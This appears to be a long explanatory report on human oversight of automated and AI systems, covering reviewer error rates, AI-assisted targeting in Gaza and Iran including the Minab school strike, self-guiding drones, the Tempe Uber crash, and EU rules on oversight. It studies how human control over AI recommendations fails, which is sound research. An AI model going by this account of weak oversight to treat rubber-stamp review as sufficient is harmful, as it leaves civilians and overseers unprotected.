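The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each, and an algorithm giving advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials in total, and the comparison used 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

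The experiment gives reason to hope that training helps, though it can't prove that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it, while civilians hardly responded to the description. But cadets aren't experienced officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with mid-career officers and non-commissioned officers, who might do better or worse.

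A more serious limitation is that the advice was wrong about half the time, an error rate no army would accept in a targeting system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more errors from automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may therefore be more likely to approve a wrong one than these cadets were. The experiment also couldn't measure what people miss when a machine gives no warning.

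### The arithmetic of review

Even a fairly good reviewer will let some wrong strikes through and stop many correct ones. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. The reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones, which stops 12 and lets 8 through. The reviewer also rejects 5% of the 980 correct recommendations, or 49. Of the 61 rejections, only 12 are correct, or about one in five.

If haste cuts the reviewer's detection rate to 20%, they will stop 4 of the 20 wrong targets and let 16 through, which is not much better than having no review. Haste is also hard to avoid, because spending a minute on each recommendation would take nearly 17 hours, while spending ten seconds would take less than three.

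Commanders notice mistaken rejections more easily than correct ones. If a reviewer wrongly rejects an attack on a rocket launcher, it may go on firing and somebody will complain, but if the reviewer rightly rejects an attack on a house, the army may never learn that a family was inside. Even a commander who knew which rejections were correct would find that four out of five were mistaken. Commanders might ask for faster approvals, demand written reasons only for rejections, or move a stubborn reviewer to another post. These measures could discourage reviewers from rejecting attacks, even though the army could still truthfully say that a person approves every strike.

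The review may still be worth having. In the example, the army gives up about four sound attacks for each wrong one it prevents, and many people would accept that if the wrong attack would have killed a family. The army loses less if a rejection leads to a second look instead of cancelling the attack, since somebody would have to re-examine only 61 targets. To judge the reviewer in such a system, the army should compare the harm the reviewer prevented with the military value of the sound attacks it gave up, because the number of mistaken vetoes alone is a poor measure.

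If better software got only 2 of the 1,000 recommendations wrong, the same reviewer would stop about one of them and mistakenly reject 50 correct ones. The job would also be duller, so the reviewer would probably become less attentive, as Bainbridge would have expected. At some point the army might do better to have the reviewer test the software instead.

The example assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of catching every kind of error. The operator who sees only a light when the munition finds a match has no chance of noticing that the match is an ambulance, and a second operator with the same light wouldn't notice either.

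### Finding time to decide

Slowing the attack down is the simplest remedy, and it might have saved the Tornado. But more time helps only if someone is assigned to use it for checking. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers let the aircraft come ten miles closer than the distance at which he had said he would fire, and the officer advising him didn't use the extra time to check its altitude. Waiting can also be dangerous. The airliner was approaching at five or six miles a minute, and if it had been an F-14 with missiles, the delay could have killed the ship's crew. Armies that use software to attack more targets, as US forces did in the war against Iran, will also be reluctant to slow down.

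Another possibility is to make the difficult judgements before combat. Before the *Vincennes* entered the Gulf, officers could have settled what evidence a captain needed before firing at an aircraft that had left a shared airfield along a civil route. Such rules cover only situations that someone foresaw. The crew of the *Vincennes* had airline timetables in the control room, but Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late. A bad rule can also cause an accident, as Patriot's broad criteria for recognising missiles did. But engineers can test a rule against thousands of recorded flights before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a judgement a captain makes in half a minute.

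A narrower policy would let machines fire without approval only at incoming missiles. This is close to the exception Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for missile defences, though they would keep a human veto. The case for automatic fire is strong when a missile will arrive before anyone can examine it, since waiting may kill the people it is aimed at and nobody is aboard the missile. But the system can mistake an aircraft for a missile. Patriot mistook the Tornado for one kind of missile and the F/A-18 for another, so this policy would have let it fire on both. Armed forces that want such a rule should keep crewed aircraft well away from the system, or make its criteria so strict that aircraft are very unlikely to meet them, even if some missiles then get through.

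A commander has much less reason to decide in seconds when the target is a building, or a radar that poses no immediate threat. If reviewers don't have time to examine every recommendation to attack such targets, the commander should attack fewer of them.

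## How much control have people had over targeting in recent wars?

In recent wars, armed forces have used software to attack more targets rather than to give reviewers more time. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used a program called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

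Maven is a decision-support system, and so is Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Some drones in Ukraine are closer to autonomous weapon systems, because they steer themselves into a target after losing contact with the pilot. In all three wars, officials or manufacturers have said that a person makes the final decision. That decision adds little human control unless the person has time to examine the target, information that doesn't come from the machine, and real power to refuse.

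### Lavender in Gaza

In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects the army could kill. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reports, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly had as many as 37,000 names. The system's dataset included some civil defence workers, which may have led it to score similar people too highly.

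Abraham's sources, who were Israeli intelligence officers, say in a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had selected someone or examining the raw intelligence. One of them called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

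The officers reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The officer had a source of information besides the score, but used it only to check that the target was a man, which did little to show whether he was a militant. The check would have caught a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker.

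The 10% figure doesn't include bystanders either. The Conversation describes two related systems that +972 reported on. Habsora recommended buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when someone on Lavender's list went home, often to his family. Even if the man belonged on the list, an attack on his home could kill everyone he lived with.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. In a statement that The Guardian printed in April 2024, the military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may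 attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination of targets while its commanders demand them faster than officers can examine them. Investigators would need records of how long each approval took and how many names officers rejected to find out what happened, and Israel has not published any. Fortune could not verify the anonymous accounts, and The Guardian's story relied on the same interviews.

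The New York Times found in December 2024 that Israel had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then turned to a little-tested AI method to find new ones. The finding makes hurried approvals more plausible, but it doesn't show that 20 seconds was typical. No inquiry with access to the military's records seems to have published findings since.

It is also unclear whether officers could refuse to approve a name. The sources said that nobody required officers to check names, but they did not say that anybody stopped officers from checking. Still, challenging a name would have been harder than approving it, because only a challenge would have required time and evidence.

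### Maven in Iran

Maven does more than Lavender reportedly did. The program, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence, and lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can also suggest targets and help rank them (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Anthropic's language model Claude worked alongside Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets.

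Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said on 11 March that people always make the final decision and that AI helps them "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" (quoted in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). His statement doesn't show how often people disagreed with the software. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how the military was using Maven, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well the system had performed.

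The pace of the attacks is better documented. After three weeks, US forces were striking between 300 and 500 targets a day. By 9 April they had struck more than 13,000, according to military figures cited by Vision of Humanity. On the first day, they struck a target about every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, since many people work at once and staff had prepared many of the targets long before the war. But commanders were under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly", Noah Sylvia of the British defence think tank RUSI said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). This pressure probably grows when the prepared targets run out, as Israel's did in Gaza.

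There are no public figures for how often Maven's recommendations in Iran were wrong. Air Force Times cites older Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved a lot since. Recognising an object is also only part of choosing a target, because identifying a building correctly doesn't establish who is inside.

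In the same war, Israel used its own methods to hunt particular people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it used informers and hacked street cameras and payment systems to kill Iran's supreme leader and, by its own count, more than 250 other senior officials. When people have already decided whom to attack, a reviewer mainly has to confirm the target's identity and check who is with him. With Lavender, the reviewer also had to judge whether the man was a militant.

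### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There was still no final death toll in July, when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, though news organisations differ on whether this includes adults. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children, which would make the attack the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

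Satellite images from 2013 show the Minab school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes, but nobody added them to the targeting database. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst had questioned the description of the site as early as 2019. The school also turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings.

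Many people first suspected AI, and military investigators considered this, but officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers could scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

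These early accounts suggest an honest mistake, but Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives a more damaging account. CNN's sources said that military databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

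If the sources are right, the commanders had the power to refuse, and a machine's output had given them a reason to do so. This is almost the reverse of automation bias. The missing information existed, but in a different system from the one the commanders relied on. Another reviewer reading the same database entry would not have saved the children. Maven may still have contributed indirectly, because commanders who can strike 1,000 targets in a day may want that many ready, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

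In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This fits the account that the database was outdated, since the missile would then have hit the building listed as the target. The mission made the same war crime finding about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians, for which the US military denies responsibility. The White House and State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

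Minab doesn't look like the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow described, because no machine chose the school. Whether a commander was reckless depends partly on what the warnings said. Ignoring a warning about this compound would be worse than ignoring a general notice that covered thousands of sites, though even the general notice was a reason to check again before bombing an inhabited area.

The clearer gap is in public accountability. The officer in charge of the Pentagon's investigation reportedly submitted a first version in April, but US Central Command kept it. By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. CNN's sources said the command had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers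 who were still launching strikes. President Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The findings were apparently still unpublished in early December. Until they are published, outsiders can't tell who saw which warnings or how long anyone spent on the target.

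The military had also lost people whose job was to ask such questions. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its programme for reducing civilian harm before the war, and that a former targeting specialist who advised it had been forced out. These advisers might not have spotted the school, but a commander in a hurry is more likely to listen to an objection if someone nearby has the job of raising it.

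### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, the main difficulty has been keeping in contact with the weapon. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by radio while watching video from its camera, and the enemy's jammers often break the connection just before it reaches the target. Some drones therefore carry software that can finish the attack. It typically works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and examines it on the video.
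2. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software records what it looks like.
3. The software finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it.
4. If the radio link fails, the drone keeps following the object until it hits.

The pilot still decides what to attack and when to let the software steer. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system as long as the software only follows the target the pilot marked. It resembles the missiles that Scharre and Horowitz counted as in-the-loop weapons because a person had picked the target.

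The pilot may lose the ability to call off the attack. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the link has failed, nobody can stop the drone when a soldier raises his hands or a civilian walks up to the vehicle. The risk is still much smaller than in the radar example, where the munition searches for two hours and nobody has seen its target. The pilot has also examined the target before those 20 seconds begin, whereas the officer using Lavender reportedly had about 20 seconds for the whole check.

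This assumes that the software keeps following the right object. If smoke hides one vehicle and the software then follows a similar one, the software has in effect chosen the target. A blurred picture can also leave the pilot unsure what the target is before the handover. In both cases, calling the strike the pilot's decision would overstate the pilot's control.

Software that searches for targets by itself would give the machine a much larger role. One Ukrainian drone maker, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporters said it always leaves the final strike to a person, according to Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*. The companies have an interest in saying this. They also say their reason is that the risk to civilians is too high,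 which may seem less compelling to them as the software improves.

Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets by itself. If so, it is an autonomous weapon system, but an enemy's description doesn't show how Russian units use it. There seem to be no public figures for either side on how often self-guiding drones hit the wrong target. There is also too little evidence to say whether self-guiding drones endanger civilians more than ordinary drones, which can crash anywhere when they lose their signal.

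Engineering can sometimes keep a person in control despite jamming. Both sides fly drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot can steer the drone or turn it away until the last moment. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, so armies still have reasons to want self-guiding drones.

### Does practice set the standard?

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that long before states agree on a treaty, armed forces help decide how much human control is enough. In a 2018 article, Bode and Hendrik Huelss wrote that norms come from law and public debate, but also from the way armed forces develop, test and use weapons, which can gradually make a practice seem normal and appropriate.

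Bode and Tom Watts applied this idea to air defences in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argued that decades of automation had left operators with too little time, and too little understanding of the system and the situation, to make a real decision. States accepted this without much discussion, so a minimal human role already looked acceptable when diplomats began to debate what meaningful human control should require.

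If Horowitz and Scharre are right that states won't outlaw weapons already in undisputed use, each new system that enters service without objection makes a strict standard harder to adopt. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* raises a related concern that AI tools become normal as they spread through armed forces, and that speed may replace human consideration.

The public statements about Gaza and Iran partly support Bode. When critics asked about AI, both the Israeli and American militaries emphasised that people make the decisions. If other governments accept that answer, a person's formal approval becomes the working standard, even if it takes only 20 seconds.

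However, a practice doesn't become a norm just because it happens. Israel denied that its officers merely approved a machine's list, which suggests that it expected others to find doing so unacceptable. After Minab, senators demanded the findings. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a congressional hearing on how the military chooses targets, including any role AI plays, and said that such decisions should not rest solely on automated recommendations. Bode's argument is most convincing where a practice is secret, because outsiders can't object to something they don't know about.

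Defenders of military AI reply that it can help people take better precautions. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope for automatic checks that would compare targets with services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. Lawfare blames the way the Pentagon selects targets rather than any use of AI, and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm.

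This is a good argument for using software to look for reasons not to attack, though armies may not welcome the legal consequence. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, and a check that takes seconds is feasible in many more cases than one that takes an analyst all day. A commander who has such a tool would therefore find it hard to justify not using it.

But at Minab the military already had a tool that had detected the changes and a database that contained warnings. Better software won't help if commanders can dismiss its warnings whenever they are in a hurry. With ten times as many strikes a day, the error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published figures that would show whether it has.

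## Does human oversight work in cars, clinics and public offices?

People also supervise machines that drive cars, examine patients and advise judges. Much like targeting officers, they have little reason to keep checking a machine that is usually right. But they often work in better conditions. A judge may have hours to consider a computer's advice, and a doctor can order another test, although someone supervising an automated car may have only seconds. Courts and hospitals also record results, so researchers can study how well people catch a machine's mistakes. People harmed by a decision can often ask a court to review it. If oversight works badly even in these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work better in war.

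Even good records can lack outcomes for one kind of decision. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the operator nearest to it can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

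One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room's instruments indicated too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

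Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the aircraft's nose when he should have lowered it. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever the pilots began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but news reports concentrated on the pilots.

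Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents. Elish's examples show that moral crumple zones occur, but we can't tell how common they are from a few famous accidents.

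### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

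| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software labels her a bicycle again, calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds off braking for one second |
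| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators sometimes met such pedestrians. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software gave no warning when the delay began.

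The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber disabled that system whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

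Vasquez had been streaming a television show, *The Voice* according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. They therefore named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

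The investigators also listed causes that Vasquez didn't control. Uber had assessed the risks poorly and had no effective measures against operator complacency. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Arizona had no process for deciding whether a company's tests were safe enough to allow. The list also included Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

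In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She could see the road, the brakes worked, and she chose to watch a show, so she deserved a good deal of blame. But her employer had made her the last safeguard in a car with known weaknesses, and had given her a dull job to do alone, with little supervision. The NTSB found that after the crash Uber restored the second operator, installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away, and left Volvo's braking switched on. Uber could have taken at least the first of these steps before Herzberg died. Prosecuting Vasquez was defensible, but it did not hold the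 people who had designed her job accountable in court.

In a moral crumple zone, somebody receives more blame than they deserve, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap. Trying to prevent one can produce the other. For example, an army creates a crumple zone if it closes the gap by making a named operator answer for every strike, but gives that operator only a light to watch and a button to press.

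### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

Many governments rely on people to catch mistakes made by software that advises judges, police and welfare officials. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

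Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to evade, since an agency only has to add somebody who approves the results. People who have real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

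Green also concludes that the promise of oversight makes bad software look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green replies that if a prediction may never change a sentence, there is no reason to consult it.

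But people can sometimes oversee software well. Green also cites a study of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the software's errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

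Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

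Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement most oversight policies expect.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about people working with generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But the combinations again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, so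 the second figure rests on much less evidence.

These results weaken the case for oversight as a way to improve accuracy. Organisations often adopt a machine because it is better than their staff, and in those cases giving staff the last word tends to make decisions worse. But averages can hide how serious the errors are. A hospital might accept an overseer who introduces several minor errors but catches the one that would have killed a patient. Few of these experiments tested people in jobs like that.

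### Losing the skill to check

Overseers may also lose skill as they use the machine, as Bainbridge predicted in 1983. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video. They included only colonoscopies done without the software.

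Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients, and afterwards in 22.4%. These experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that the software caused the decline. The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and the doctors performed many more examinations in the second, so they may have been more tired. But if the effect is real, extra time can't solve the problem it creates for oversight, because a doctor who has stopped searching the picture independently won't notice what the software has missed.

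### When oversight helped

The evidence suggests that people are more likely to help if they are good at the task themselves or know something that the software doesn't. In experiments that Green cites, they also seem to do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer, because the answer then has less chance to influence them. Training that includes cases where the machine is wrong can help people notice errors, but it doesn't eliminate automation bias.

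In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but they can't say whether dividing the work caused the improvement. Dividing the work may also do little for oversight, since a person who does a separate part of the job isn't checking the machine's part.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to divide decisions between software and people that keeps a person involved in the hard ones. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It decides by itself when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when there are several. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. However, when the software produces a single answer that is wrong, nobody is there to question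 it.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education, policing, border control and the courts. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and so prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to:

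- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

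These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect. The amendment didn't change the duties themselves. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

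The evidence suggests that some of the duties will achieve little. Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence, because the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check. The word "effectively" could be more useful. Sterz and colleagues read it as setting a minimum standard for oversight. If courts agree, a company could not comply just by installing a stop button and appointing someone to press it.

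The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the munition in the radar example.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues also propose a general test. A person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what results from it;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what they could do about a risk;
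- self-control, meaning that they can decide what to do and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks they are there to reduce.

A person is morally responsible for what they do about a risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These requirements roughly match the usual control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility, so they can help to identify a moral crumple zone, where people take the blame without adequately meeting those conditions.

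In Tempe, Vasquez had causal power, since she could have braked. She would have had enough knowledge if she had looked at the road, even without a warning from the software. Her self-control is more debatable. Sterz and colleagues say oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person can't help losing concentration, and they give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles. But boredom didn't force Vasquez to stream a show, and she lacked fitting intentions while she watched it. An operator who tried to pay attention but drifted off would deserve much less blame, and the company that designed the job would deserve more.

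Employers can affect all four conditions. A workable override gives overseers causal power, and enough time lets them find out what is happening. Making them explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to write a report only when they overrule the machine, they may stop overruling it. Overseers can also have conflicting duties. For example, a personnel manager who is supposed to fill a post with the highest-scoring candidate may be reluctant to question whether the scores are fair. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that people are more likely to have the right intentions if the work is motivating and satisfying.

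The test sets no fixed level of power or knowledge for overseers, because the level they need varies with the job. A factory worker may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to ignore a recommendation. Somebody still has to set the standard and check whether overseers meet it.

### Moving the burden to institutions

Green would require agencies to explain in writing, before adopting software for important decisions, why it is suitable, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the software without democratic approval. If the software were too unreliable or violated people's rights, promising to have a person check it would not be enough.

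A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows why he wants this. Police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed the detectives' "sloppy" work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. The detectives had been careless, but the chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

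Institutional review also has weaknesses. An agency can write a persuasive case for software it has already decided to buy, and the public may not have the expertise to challenge it. Review before adoption can't anticipate every unusual case, so a person refused a benefit still needs somebody who can listen and change the decision. Green doesn't propose removing the people who do this, but he wants agencies to prove that these people can do what the agencies say they will.

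Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. They recommend several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, while a developer checks thousands of scans and may see patterns of error that no radiologist could notice from individual patients. A compliance officer can order changes to the system. The layers help only if the people in them talk to one another and somebody has the authority to stop using the system.

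After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended something similar for test cars. It wanted Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a permit. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to explain beforehand why one person, alone at night in a car that mostly drove itself, would keep watching the road.

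## How can control be designed into a system and tested?

A plan like the one the NTSB wanted for test cars is useful only if engineers can build what it describes and inspectors can check that they did. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties specific enough to work on. The group included the philosophers Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven as well as engineers and designers. They illustrated the properties with two imagined systems, an automated car and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

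### Four properties

A system should have an explicit domain in which its use is morally acceptable, and should stay inside it. Carmakers already define an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask where it ought to drive itself. For the munition in the radar example, engineers would list the conditions in which its sensors work. Lawyers, intelligence staff and people who know the local hospitals would then mark places where it should not search, even if its sensors would work there.

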